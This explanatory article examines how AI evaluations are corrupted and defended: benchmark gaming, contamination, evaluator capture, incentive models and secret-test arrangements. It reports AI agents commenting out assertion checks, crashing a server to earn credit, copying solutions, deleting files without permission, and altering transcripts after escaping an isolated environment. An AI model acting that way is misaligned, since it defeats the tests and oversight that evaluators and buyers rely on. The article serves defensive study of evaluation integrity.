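# Protecting AI evaluators from manipulation and capture

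## What AI evaluators do and how they can be corrupted

An AI evaluator is an organization outside an AI company that designs, runs or certifies tests of AI systems. University groups, independent laboratories, auditing firms and government institutes do this work. They estimate how safely a system behaves and what it can do, such as writing software or finding security holes. They report to people who cannot examine the system themselves. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, calls outside evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI.

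AI evaluators mainly use benchmarks, which score AI systems on a fixed set of tasks so that people can compare them. A benchmark score can be false in ways that can't be detected from the number alone. A company may have trained its system on the test questions, the system may have altered the program that grades it, or the evaluator may have softened its report to keep a client. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues reviewed about 110 critical publications from 2014 to 2024 and found gamed results, leaked test questions and misaligned incentives among the recurring complaints. How well evaluators can defend themselves against corruption depends on where in a test it occurs.

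### A coding test from start to finish

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well AI systems repair faulty software. Its staff collect 200 faults from real programs. One is in a public library's program, which charges a late fee on books returned on the due date. For each fault, a staff member writes a task consisting of the program's code, a description of the fault and the criteria for success. The evaluator publishes ten tasks as samples and keeps the other 190 as a held-out set, hidden from the companies whose systems it scores. It withholds them to prevent contamination, which occurs when test questions or answers are in a system's training data or within its reach during the test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also withholds test data from developers in an evaluation programme it launched in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation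 Program to Benchmark Performance*.

The next part is the harness, the software that gives tasks to a system, supplies its tools and collects its answers. For the library task, the harness sets up an isolated copy of the program, lets the system read and edit files and run commands, and saves a transcript of every step. A system that uses tools in this way to work through a problem is called an AI agent.

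Because an agent's output varies from run to run, the evaluator repeats each task and must decide what counts as success. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* shows that an agent that solves a task 75% of the time will solve it three times in three runs only about 42% of the time. If one success in three is enough, the figure is about 98%. The evaluator can therefore, without cheating, change a result greatly by choosing the rule.

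The grader is the program, person or model that decides whether an answer earns credit. In the repair test, it is a program that runs twelve checks on the library's code. The faulty version failed three of them, and a repair earns credit only if it passes all twelve. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark built from fault reports in popular Python projects, uses the same scheme. No simple program can judge whether the repaired code is also easy to read, so the evaluator uses an AI judge, a language model that grades the code against a written list of criteria. The International Network advises evaluators to compare such a judge's marks with human marks on a sample.

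One company's system solves 133 of the 190 tasks, or 70%, and ranks first on the evaluator's public leaderboard. The evaluator also writes a report on how safely the system behaved. On a second leaderboard, visitors see two repairs side by side and vote for the better one.

People then act on the results, as when a bank buys the top-scoring system. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes how such buyers use scores as stand-ins for abilities they cannot assess directly. Investors and public funders also look at scores when they allocate capital, which directs money to high scorers and makes the next high score more valuable. AI companies use test results in their own safety decisions. For example, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* ties accurate measurement to the company's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for handling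 dangerous capabilities. Test results can also lead to legal duties. Eriksson and colleagues point to the EU AI Act, under which benchmarks are to inform accuracy and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems and help determine which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk".

These uses can give companies opposite incentives. A company that sells coding software wants a high score on the repair test, but it may prefer a low score on a test of whether its system could help someone build a weapon, since a high score there can bring restrictions.

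### Gaming, tampering, capture and error

Gaming means raising a score, within the letter of the rules, without a matching gain in what the test's designer wants to measure. On a test of dangerous abilities, where a low score is better, it means lowering the score without a matching drop in those abilities. Tampering means interfering with the questions, the votes, the grader or the record of results. Manipulation covers both. Capture means that an evaluator's own choices shift towards the interests of those it evaluates.

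Many false scores involve none of these. If the library task asks for a new script without naming the folder it belongs in, but the grader looks in one particular folder, a capable system can fail through no fault of its own. Anthropic describes this defect from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Such errors are common even in prominent tests. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%. Both figures can be right, since a broken task may still be solvable.

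Honest error and gaming are easy to confuse because the first can lead to the second. The independent auditor found checks that required the exact class names (labels for parts of a program) used in the original repair. A capable system that picks a different name fails such a check, while one that has memorised the original code passes. The faulty check is the evaluator's error, and a score that rises because of it is gaming. Some models also copied solutions from the projects' stored histories, and the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro as a result, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

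Sometimes it is unclear what the designer of a task intended. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy. In Anthropic's view, the loophole gave the customer a better result. Nobody can say whether using it was cheating or good service without a written statement of what the task should measure.

Four cases show where the lines fall.

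**Training on similar problems.** The company writes thousands of repair exercises in the style of the ten sample tasks and trains its system on them. This is legitimate if the system also gets better at repairing unfamiliar programs, because its ability has then risen with its score. If the system has only learned patterns specific to this test, the company has gamed it. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) propose a check in *Benchmark Contamination*. Before scoring, the tester chooses a set of changes that don't affect the skill required, such as new names and numbers, and then reports the scores on both the original and the altered tasks. A gap larger than chance would produce is evidence, though not proof, that the system relies on patterns specific to the test.

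Developers train on tasks that closely resemble test tasks, and some check for overlap. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test questions from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Such a search can find copied questions but cannot establish whether the model's ability has improved along with its score.

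**Training on the actual questions.** A system trained on a test's questions can recall the answers instead of working them out. Whether this counts as manipulation depends on how the company got the questions and what the rules allow. Published questions may slip into training data when a company collects text from the web, which contaminates the score although nobody manipulated anything. A company that knowingly trains on published questions, under rules that do not forbid it, is gaming the test. If it takes withheld questions, it is tampering, because their secrecy is part of the test. These classifications still apply if the company rewords the questions. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a fairly small model trained on rephrased test questions reached GPT-4's level, while the usual search for matching word sequences missed the overlap.

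**Editing the grader.** If the agent cannot fix the late-fee fault and deletes the three failing checks instead, that is tampering, even if nobody wanted it to happen. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched past test records at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models. They found agents that had commented out assertion checks, lines that halt a program when a condition fails, to pass SWE-bench Verified tasks. On an internal security benchmark, agents crashed the target server with a flood of traffic instead of exploiting the flaw that the task was about. Hamin and Edelman class both as "grader gaming". On the narrower definition, disabling the grader's checks is tampering, while crashing the server is gaming, because the grader stayed intact but gave credit for the wrong achievement. The difference matters for defence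 because locking the grader's files would stop agents from disabling the checks but not from crashing the server.

**Softening a report to keep a client.** The evaluator's staff see the agent delete files it had no permission to touch. In their draft, they call this "a serious failure". The company, which pays for a third of the evaluator's work, objects, and the evaluator changes the phrase to "an occasional irregularity" before publishing. Every score is accurate, but the wording misleads readers. This is capture, which can happen without a bribe and perhaps without a conscious decision. One softened report is weak evidence of capture, because honest reviewers also change their wording. The evidence would be much stronger if the changes always favoured paying clients.

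### Who can attack which step

| Who | What they know | What they can touch | Where they can attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | The scoring rules, the sample tasks, its earlier scores, and any task that passes through its servers | Training data, the version it submits, the evaluator's fees and access | Task secrecy, the run, the published results and report |
| The AI system | Its instructions and whatever its tools can reach | Files, commands, and the internet if the harness allows it | The run, the grader, the transcript |
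| Outside voters | The two answers on the screen, and any clue to who made them | Their votes | The voting leaderboard |
| The evaluator's funders | The evaluator's plans, and sometimes its questions | Budgets and contract terms | The choice of tasks, the report |
| The evaluator's staff | The questions, the answers and all results | Nearly everything | Every step up to publication |

A company can see more of a test than the phrase "held-out set" suggests. Evaluators commonly test a commercial model by sending tasks to its owner's servers, where the questions arrive in plain text, as *Double Blind Evals* (2026) points out. An evaluator could instead run the model on its own machines, but it would need a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The paper reports no known case of an outside evaluator receiving a leading model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark.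 In the repair test, the 190 tasks therefore stay secret after the first run only if the company doesn't read them in its own logs.

A company can also learn about hidden tasks from the scores of earlier submissions and fit its system to those tasks, which is called adaptive overfitting. Or it can present its results selectively. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for Meta's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks.

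The AI system being tested can corrupt an evaluation without help by earning credit in a way the designer did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Estimates of its frequency vary with the test. In CAISI's records, Hamin and Edelman estimated that successful cheating accounted for at least 0.1 to 0.3% of results on two public benchmarks and at least 4.8% on the internal one. *CheatBench* (2026), which was built to measure cheating across ten categories of task, reports that current agents "often cheat".

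Voters see the least of any evaluator, but they can coordinate their votes. *TRUST* (2026), a proposal for decentralised AI services, lists four threats to leaderboards: organised voting campaigns, contamination, selective submission and filtering results after the fact.

Funders and staff have the most access to an evaluation's questions. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems built by the research organisation Epoch AI, and then advertised its o3 model with a FrontierMath score. According to Branford and Kraft, the two organisations kept the funding private until o3's release and had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Outsiders therefore had to rely on a promise when they needed a safeguard, although the arrangement is not evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems.

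Defending one step of an evaluation leaves the others open to attack, as an experiment in *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) shows. Scripted attacks on machine-learning tasks either altered the evaluation code or leaked test data into training. With no defence, both attacks succeeded in every run. Locking the evaluation code stopped all the alterations but none of the leaks, and blocking access to the test data did the reverse, so with either defence alone the attacker still corrupted every result. Because the attacks were scripted, the experiment measures how well the defences work, but not how often agents attempt such attacks unprompted.

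### What counts as protection

No evaluator can promise that nobody will manipulate its test. When a company keeps its weights and training data private, an outsider cannot confirm that the test questions were absent from training, which is why Angulo and colleagues accept "unknown" as an honest entry on their disclosure form. A more useful standard is to consider an evaluator protected if its result is hard to falsify and somebody is likely to discover a falsification.

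*Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a family of English-French language models, includes a simple mathematical model of when developers benefit from training on test data. Each developer *i* chooses a level of contamination *c*ᵢ between 0, for no test data in training, and 1, for nothing else. Its gain is proportional to the difference between *c*ᵢ and the average level among all developers. Contamination also does direct harm, since heavy training on test data can weaken a system's general abilities, and it carries a probability of detection *p*(*c*ᵢ) that rises from *p*(0) = 0 to *p*(1) = 1. If the extra gain never exceeds the direct harm, developers do best without contamination. Under other values, every developer does best at the same level *c*\*, and none can do better by changing its level alone. No developer then gains an advantage, so the ranking is the same as it would be without contamination,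 but all of them bear the harm and the risk of detection. The model is a simplification, and its linear gain does not exactly match the paper's own measurements at high levels of contamination. It still identifies two things that an evaluator can try to change, which are how much cheating harms the developer and how likely it is to be detected.

How expensive a safeguard must be to defeat depends on what the score is worth. A safeguard that costs ten thousand dollars to defeat may be enough for a hobbyists' leaderboard but useless for a test that decides whether a company may sell its product.

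Finding cheating depends on keeping records and reviewing them. CAISI had too many transcripts for people to review, so it gave language models a list of known forms of cheating, plus a category for new ones, and had them score each transcript (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*). This works only if the transcripts are genuine. Angulo and colleagues note that when models under test broke out of their isolated environment in July 2026, investigators found that the transcripts had been altered. The repair test's harness should therefore store its records where the agent cannot reach them.

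When a captured evaluator softens a report, it holds all the evidence of the change. The change is likely to be discovered only if someone outside the evaluator has the right to see the transcripts and earlier drafts.

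## Whether a test still works when companies know the scoring rules

A company can raise its score falsely without stealing a question or touching the grader. In the repair test, it can study the ten sample tasks and the rule that a repair must pass every check, then prepare its system for them, much as a student prepares for an exam from past papers. On a pessimistic view, this eventually ruins any test with public rules. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

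1. Companies know how the evaluator awards marks.
2. They gain from a higher score.
3. The score is only a stand-in for quality, which here means skill at repairing software.
4. Some spending raises the score more cheaply than it raises quality.
5. Companies therefore spend on the score, and it stops tracking quality.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

The conclusion is a form of Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He was writing about monetary policy. A central bank might notice that spending follows the money supply, then find that the link breaks once it controls the money supply to steer spending. A popular version, quoted in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), is that when a measure becomes a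 target, it "ceases to be a good measure".

In the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell made a related argument that the more people rely on a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. Campbell's law implies that a company chasing a coding score may not only mislead buyers but also neglect work that would have made its software better.

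Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which a measure can fail.

- **Regressional.** A score reflects quality plus other things, such as luck, so choosing the top scorer partly means choosing the luckiest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Suppose that quality and luck each account for half of the variation in scores and both follow a bell curve. A system that scores 10 points above average is then, on average, only 5 points better than average.
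- **Extremal.** A link that holds in the ordinary range breaks at the extremes. Short repairs are often better than long ones, so an evaluator might give marks for brevity. A system trained hard for brevity may then produce one-line patches that hide faults.
- **Causal.** The score and quality go together, but raising one does not raise the other. Good programmers may write more comments in their code, yet adding comments to a bad repair doesn't fix it.
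- **Adversarial.** Somebody deliberately exploits the measure. A company might train its system to use the exact class names that a careless grader expects.

Publishing the rules makes deliberate exploitation easier, but keeping them secret would not solve all four problems. Luck affects a ranking even if the companies know nothing about the test. An evaluator that knows how much luck is involved can correct for it, which is why *Embedded Agency* treats this problem, the regressional variant, as the easiest to overcome.

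The damage from chasing a measure also varies. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which chasing the measure too far is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount, and that chasing the measure can make things worse if such differences are relatively common. An evaluator should therefore worry most about tricks that earn a lot of credit for almost no skill, such as disabling the checks.

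### How a company divides its effort

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a similar problem, in which an employer can measure only some of an employee's tasks. If pay depends heavily on the measured tasks, the employee neglects the others. AI companies face the same choice about where to put their effort when they prepare for a test.

Suppose a company has ten units of effort to divide between real improvement and test-specific preparation. The repair test has two parts, one with unfamiliar programs and one with tasks that closely resemble the published samples. For simplicity, improvement raises only the result on unfamiliar programs, and preparation raises only the result on familiar tasks. Both have diminishing returns, with *n* units of effort raising the relevant result by 10√*n* points. Quality rises by the same amount as the result on unfamiliar programs.

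Let *w* be the weight of the unfamiliar programs in the total score, *r* the units spent on improvement and *p* the units spent on preparation. The score then rises by

10*w*√*r* + 10(1 − *w*)√*p*, where *r* + *p* = 10.

The company does best when one more scrap of effort would earn the same on either part. That happens when *r*/*p* = (*w*/(1 − *w*))², which gives these results:

| Weight of unfamiliar programs | Units on improvement | Units on preparation | Rise in score | Rise in quality |
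|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 31.6 | 0 |
| 25% | 1 | 9 | 25.0 | 10.0 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| 75% | 9 | 1 | 25.0 | 30.0 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 31.6 | 31.6 |

Raising the weight of the unfamiliar programs from 25% to 75% moves eight of the ten units from preparation to improvement. The score rises by 25 points at either weight, but quality rises three times as much at 75%. Buyers therefore need to know the weights as well as the score.

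Holmström and Milgrom also showed that an employer may do better with weaker incentives when important work is hard to measure. For AI tests, this would mean attaching less money or prestige to a score, so that companies listen more to customers who notice bad repairs. An evaluator can rarely do this alone, because buyers, investors and governments decide what a score is worth.

### When preparation is not the cheapest route

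One premise of the pessimistic argument is that companies know the scoring rules, and they often do. For example, HELM, a suite of language-model tests from Stanford University, publishes its questions, scoring programs and results, according to Truong, Wang and colleagues in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* Secret rules also tend to leak over time.

Companies usually have an incentive to raise their scores, though it is weaker where buyers run their own trials before choosing a system. A score is nearly always a stand-in for something else, but the difference can be small. For example, if a customer wants a proof of a particular theorem, a proof-checking program measures almost exactly that.

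The premise that preparation takes little effort is the most doubtful. Truong and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, but none of ten recent ones. The sample is tiny, but the contrast suggests that the model had memorised the older problems. The test shows how little effort preparation can take when a system has seen the questions, but not that knowing the scoring rules has the same effect.

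Preparing for a known rule can also be good. Early research on how people respond to automated decisions treated all such responses as gaming, but later work recognised that some are real self-improvement. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Designing Evaluation Rules That Are Robust to Strategic Behavior* works out when an evaluator can encourage improvement. In their model, the evaluator announces a rule, and the person or company being evaluated then decides how to use a limited amount of effort. A rule can lead them to improve only if no other use of the same effort would produce better measured results. If any reasonable rule can encourage improvement, a weighted sum of the measured results can too.

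In a second version of the repair test, one part covers fixing faults and the other covers explaining them. A unit of real improvement adds 2 points to each part, while a unit of preparation adds 3 points to one part and none to the other.

If only fault-fixing counts, preparation earns 3 points per unit and improvement earns 2, so the company spends all ten units on preparation. If the evaluator adds the fault-fixing and explanation scores together, improvement earns 4 points per unit and preparation still earns 3, so the company spends all ten units on improvement, even though it knows every rule. Uneven weights can make preparation the better choice again. If fault-fixing counts three times as much as explanation, a unit of preparation for fault-fixing earns 9 points and a unit of improvement earns 8.

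Sometimes no set of weights will work. Suppose a unit of preparation earned 5 points instead of 3. The company could spend five units preparing for each part and gain 25 points on each, while ten units of improvement would gain only 20 on each.

Adding more parts makes the test safer, because the company has to prepare separately for each one, whereas real skill helps with all of them. With ten equally weighted parts, a unit of improvement earns 20 points in total, so preparing for a single part would have to earn more than 20 points to be the better choice. Driving examiners similarly publish what they look for, but for most learners the easiest way to pass is to learn to drive. An evaluator can safely publish the rules of a test this broad.

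Breadth does little to protect a test with public questions, because an AI system can memorise thousands of answers with little effort for each. The evaluator also has to know which kinds of work actually improve a system. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* proves that designing a rule to encourage improvement requires solving a problem of cause and effect. In the repair test, the evaluator would have to find out whether practice on the sample tasks makes a system better at repairing other programs, rather than assume the 2 and 3 points used in the example.

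A test score can still be useful even if companies prepare for the test. As in the *Gaperon* model, the ranking stays correct if every company gains equally. That may be enough for a buyer who wants the best system, but not for a regulator who needs to know whether a system is safe enough to release.

### A simulation of withheld questions and weights

Evaluators could instead keep the scoring rules secret from companies. Dave and colleagues built a simulation to study the effects of withholding an evaluator's questions and the weights it gives to different abilities. The simulated market contains six AI companies, an evaluator, a news outlet, a regulator, four types of funder and 51 groups of users. Each run lasts 40 rounds, and each round represents a month. In every round, the companies divide their budgets between research, safety and product work, the evaluator publishes scores, and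 then users, the regulator and the funders react. The companies, the regulator and the funders were controlled by language models in some runs and by fixed rules in others.

Each company has a level of skill in reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work. A benchmark score is a weighted sum of these levels, plus random noise. User satisfaction is also a weighted sum of these levels, but its weights reflect what each group of users needs. The researchers measured the gap between a company's benchmark score and user satisfaction, giving the most weight to users whose needs resemble what the benchmark covers. A positive gap means that the score overstates how satisfied those users are.

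Dave and colleagues compared a market in which all 13 benchmarks were public with one in which all were withheld. In the runs with language models, withholding the benchmarks narrowed the gap on 10 of them and widened it on 3, which covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap widened on those 3 in all 10 runs with the main model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the rule-based runs, the gap narrowed on 9 of the 13.

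The gap could widen because the withheld benchmarks weighted the six skills differently from the public ones. The public version of the clinical benchmark mostly measures knowledge. The withheld version gives more weight to reasoning, which the companies had developed further because the benchmarks as a whole rewarded it. Suppose a company has a level of 0.5 in knowledge and 0.7 in reasoning. Moving a tenth of the total weight from knowledge to reasoning raises its score by 0.02, although its system is no better at medicine. When the researchers gave the withheld benchmarks the same weights as the public ones, the pattern disappeared, and each benchmark's gap widened in 40 to 70% of runs, roughly what chance would produce.

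These results do not test the pessimistic argument directly, because the simulation never compared known rules with unknown ones. In every version, including the public one, companies had to infer the exact weights from their scores. In the rule-based runs, 93 to 96% of the change in the gap came from scoring the same skills with different weights, and hardly any came from companies changing their investments. The simulation therefore gives little reason to think that secrecy made companies prepare less for the tests.

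Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not as a prediction about real markets. They set the benchmark weights by hand, and those choices affect which gaps widen. When the initial set of benchmarks included a test of specialist knowledge, the clinical and legal gaps never widened in rule-based runs. When they counted only the users who care most about safety, the gap switched between narrowing and widening on four of the 13 benchmarks. They also leave open whether any real benchmark weights its hidden questions differently from its public ones.

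It does suggest that evaluators can check whether the hidden tasks match the test's description. If the repair test is described as covering web programs and databases equally, its 190 hidden tasks should include equal numbers of each. Otherwise, keeping the tasks secret may protect a score that measures the wrong thing.

### Which parts of a test to publish

Truong and colleagues propose a compromise between open and secret tests. They would publish a benchmark's design and withhold its content. The design is what the benchmark aims to measure and the evidence that its scores measure it. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for marking answers and the formula that combines the marks into a score.

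For the repair test, the evaluator would publish a definition of the skill and an explanation of how its staff chose the faults. It might also publish a study of whether high-scoring systems do well on real maintenance work. It would withhold the 190 tasks, the checks and the weights.

Truong and colleagues point to older tests that work similarly. The College Board, which runs the SAT exam for American university applicants, keeps current questions secret but publishes test specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. NIST withheld the images it used to test face-recognition software but published its procedures and detailed results, including differences in error rates between demographic groups.

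Part of the case for hiding the scoring formula comes from economic theory. Truong and colleagues cite work by Ederer, Holden and Meyer on an evaluator who announces two possible sets of weights and then picks one at random. This approach can work better than the best fully transparent rule if the company dislikes risk and knows more than the evaluator about its own strengths.

The two-part repair test shows why randomness can help. Suppose the evaluator can mark only one part and tosses a coin to choose it after the companies have submitted their systems. A unit of preparation for either part now earns 1.5 points on average, because half the time the evaluator marks the other part. A unit of improvement still earns 2, whichever part the evaluator marks. Improvement is now the better choice, even if the evaluator tells everyone about the coin toss in advance.

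Critics object to the compromise from both sides. Advocates of full openness argue that hidden content can conceal bias and mistakes and favours anyone with privileged access. They would counter contamination by continually adding new questions. The faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro support their concern, since an outside auditor could find the faults only by reading the tasks. Advocates of full secrecy reply that AI systems can memorise almost anything an evaluator releases, so protecting the score matters more than letting others reproduce it.

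Secrecy can also make a test less accurate. Truong and colleagues describe research by Ghalme and colleagues on what they call the "price of opacity". If an evaluator doesn't know what companies believe about a hidden rule, it can't predict how they will respond, and it may design a worse test than if the rule were public. A company that guesses the rule wrongly might also work on skills that nobody needs. Companies that share information can guess better than those that work alone, which gives them an advantage unrelated to quality.

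The proposal is also unclear about whether evaluators should publish the scoring formula. Truong and colleagues list it among the content to withhold, but elsewhere they call for open scoring methods. Buyers cannot tell what a 25-point rise means without the formula's weights.

Evaluators have a stronger reason to withhold current questions than to withhold the scoring formula. Once a company has the questions, it can easily memorise the answers, however broad the test is. Knowing the formula helps a company cheat only if narrow preparation raises its score more easily than real improvement does. The repair test's evaluator should withhold its 190 tasks and their checks, but publish its scoring weights if the test covers enough different skills. If the evaluator cannot make the test that broad, it can publish a list of possible parts and choose among them at random after it receives the systems.

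## Keeping test questions secret

The repair test's 190 tasks stay secret only while everyone who holds a copy protects it. The staff who write the tasks have copies, and so does any company whose servers run a system during the test. Some copies will probably leak, so the evaluator also needs a way to detect contamination.

### How questions escape

The simplest way for test questions to enter training data is through publication. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, consider contamination "increasingly inevitable" at the current size of training sets. People discuss published questions on forums, translate them and copy them into other collections, so a developer who avoids the benchmark's own website can still collect them elsewhere.

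Sometimes a secret question has a public answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem in Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark that no model had solved before. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, the model appeared to have found a 2011 research paper that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had never heard of the paper. The repair test has a similar weakness, because its faults come from real programs and somebody may already have posted the real repairs.

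The people who write the questions can also leak them. Epoch AI had its mathematicians sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to email problems or put them into Overleaf or Colab, online tools for writing papers and running code. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a January 2025 post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes these rules. Careless copying is probably a bigger danger than theft, since a problem pasted into an online service is then stored on someone else's computers.

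Finally, running the test exposes the questions. Truong and colleagues contrast AI systems with people taking the SAT, who remember little of what they read and rarely spread it widely. The owner of a commercial model receives the full text of every question each time the evaluator asks it. If the model can search the web, it may also enter parts of a question into a search engine.

Outsiders can't easily find out what a company does with this text. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a score of 0 for disclosing how it acquires training data. The report also quotes OpenAI's statement that the data behind its o3 and o4-mini models includes information that users "provide or generate". That doesn't show that OpenAI trains on evaluators' questions. OpenAI also offers some customers a service that stores none of their data, as a reader pointed out in the LessWrong discussion,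 but evaluators have to rely on the company's account of what happens to their questions.

### How evaluators detect contamination

The easiest precaution is for the evaluator to put a marker string, a long random sequence of characters, in every file of the test. Developers can then search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. Outsiders can check a finished model by giving it the first half of the string. If the model supplies the rest, it almost certainly trained on text containing the string, which is too long and random to guess.

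That text may not have included the questions, however, since an article about the benchmark might quote only the string. The opposite mistake, missing a model that was trained on the questions, is more likely because anyone who copies a question into a forum post will probably leave the string out. A developer who wants to cheat can also delete the string and keep the rest of the file.

Auditors can instead search for the test questions in the training data. Wohnig and colleagues cite audits that found overlaps of more than 45% on question-answering benchmarks. Searches for matching word sequences need at least partial knowledge of the training data, which most companies keep private, and they miss rephrased questions. Another method, which needs only access to the model, is to hide one option in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to fill it in. GPT-4 did so correctly in 57% of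 cases on MMLU, a public test of academic subjects, well above chance. However, a knowledgeable model can sometimes work out the likely missing option, so a correct guess doesn't prove memorisation.

An evaluator can check for memorisation without inspecting training data by writing new questions in the same way as the old ones and comparing a model's scores on the two sets. A model that solves 80% of the old repair tasks but only 65% of the new ones may have memorised some of the old ones, or the new ones may be harder. To rule out a difference in difficulty, the evaluator can write all the questions together and withhold a random selection. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said in a post quoted by Search Engine Journal that Epoch was choosing FrontierMath's held-out problems at random from a larger set.

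Random selection makes the comparison fair, but it is imprecise when the sets are small. If a model solves about half the questions and each set has 50, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to about 20 percentage points. With 500 questions in each set, that gap falls to about 6 points. The method also misses training that raises both scores equally, such as practice on thousands of questions in the same style. Once the evaluator has sent a new set to a company's servers, it no longer counts as new.

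Evaluators can also use questions written after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. Comparing GPT-4's results on old and recent Codeforces problems was a small example. Companies report the cutoff themselves, and they sometimes update a model later. A question that seems new may also be an old one with the names changed. Even a large fall in scores on questions written after the cutoff is ambiguous if those questions are harder.

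Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a stronger version, in which the answers did not exist either. The benchmark consists of 68 questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were unsolved in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof. The questions can be public because there is no answer key to steal. Epoch AI gives each model one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. People or AI systems have since solved 17 of the problems, but the latest published training cutoff of any model tested was June 2026, before any of the solutions appeared. Once solutions enter training data, those problems will no longer be useful for testing later models. Most other fields, including software repair, lack a supply of unanswered questions whose answers a computer can check.

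### Ways to run a secret test

To run a test, the model and the questions have to be on the same computer. The evaluator can send the questions to the company, the company can send the model to the evaluator, or both can send their material to a machine that neither can look inside.

ARC Prize, the non-profit organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, uses the first two arrangements. In the original ARC-AGI puzzles, a solver sees a few examples of coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize divides its puzzles into three sets:

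1. Anyone can download the public set and practise on it.
2. ARC Prize uses the semi-private set to test commercial models. It sends these puzzles to the provider's servers and relies on the provider's agreement not to keep them or train on them.
3. It reserves the private set for a competition in which entrants hand over their programs. The programs run without an internet connection, so they can't send the puzzles out.

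With the semi-private set, the evaluator has to trust every provider it has ever tested, because one leak is enough to spoil the set. Wohnig and colleagues rate ARC-AGI's resistance to contamination as only partial. With the private set, the evaluator doesn't have to trust the entrants, but they have to trust the organisers with their programs. A company that keeps its model's weights secret is unlikely to do that, so the most closely guarded puzzles are of little use for testing the best-known commercial models.

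NIST's tests of face-recognition software work like the private set. A vendor gives NIST a working copy of its software, and NIST runs it on its own computers against photographs the vendor never sees. According to Truong and colleagues, NIST ran every vendor's software in its 2006 test on the same data in the same environment. NIST often keeps the photographs secret even after a test ends, so that a vendor can't tune its next version to them.

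The vendors must trust NIST to protect their software and treat them equally, and the public must trust it to choose suitable photographs. Truong and colleagues rate trust in NIST as high because it is a neutral government body. A private evaluator would find it harder to get the same access, especially if it also sold services to a vendor's competitors. Handing over a leading AI model is also riskier than handing over a face-recognition program. Anyone who copied the weights would have a product that was expensive to develop and may have dangerous abilities.

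An evaluator that can't avoid sending questions to a company can limit the damage by replacing them. LiveBench, a benchmark of general language-model skills, adds new questions every month and publishes the old ones after use. Wohnig and colleagues propose PeerBench, a similar system that would retire a fixed share of its questions every round and never reuse a published question for scoring.

The protection gained by replacing test tasks between rounds depends on the share replaced. Suppose a company's system can solve 70% of new repair tasks, but the company kept all 190 tasks from the first round and trained the system on the answers. If the evaluator replaces a fifth of them, the system would solve all 152 old tasks and about 27 of the 38 new ones, for a score of 94%. Replacing half would lower the score to 85%, and replacing all of them would lower it to 70%. The evaluator could also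 report the score on the new tasks separately, although a score based on 38 tasks could be off by 15 points.

Someone must keep writing good questions, and users must trust that each round is about as hard as the last. Wohnig and colleagues criticise LiveBench for depending on one team's willingness to maintain it. PeerBench would divide the work among many outside validators, who would write questions, review each other's work and lose standing if they misbehaved. This would reduce dependence on one team but give more people a chance to leak a question.

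The third arrangement uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose processor encrypts the contents so that even the machine's owner can't read them. A test could run as follows:

1. The company and the evaluator agree on a program that will run the test, and both inspect it.
2. The program is loaded into the enclave. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that its manufacturer installed.
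3. Both sides check the signature and fingerprint to confirm that the enclave contains the program they agreed on.
4. The company sends its encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends its encrypted questions. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
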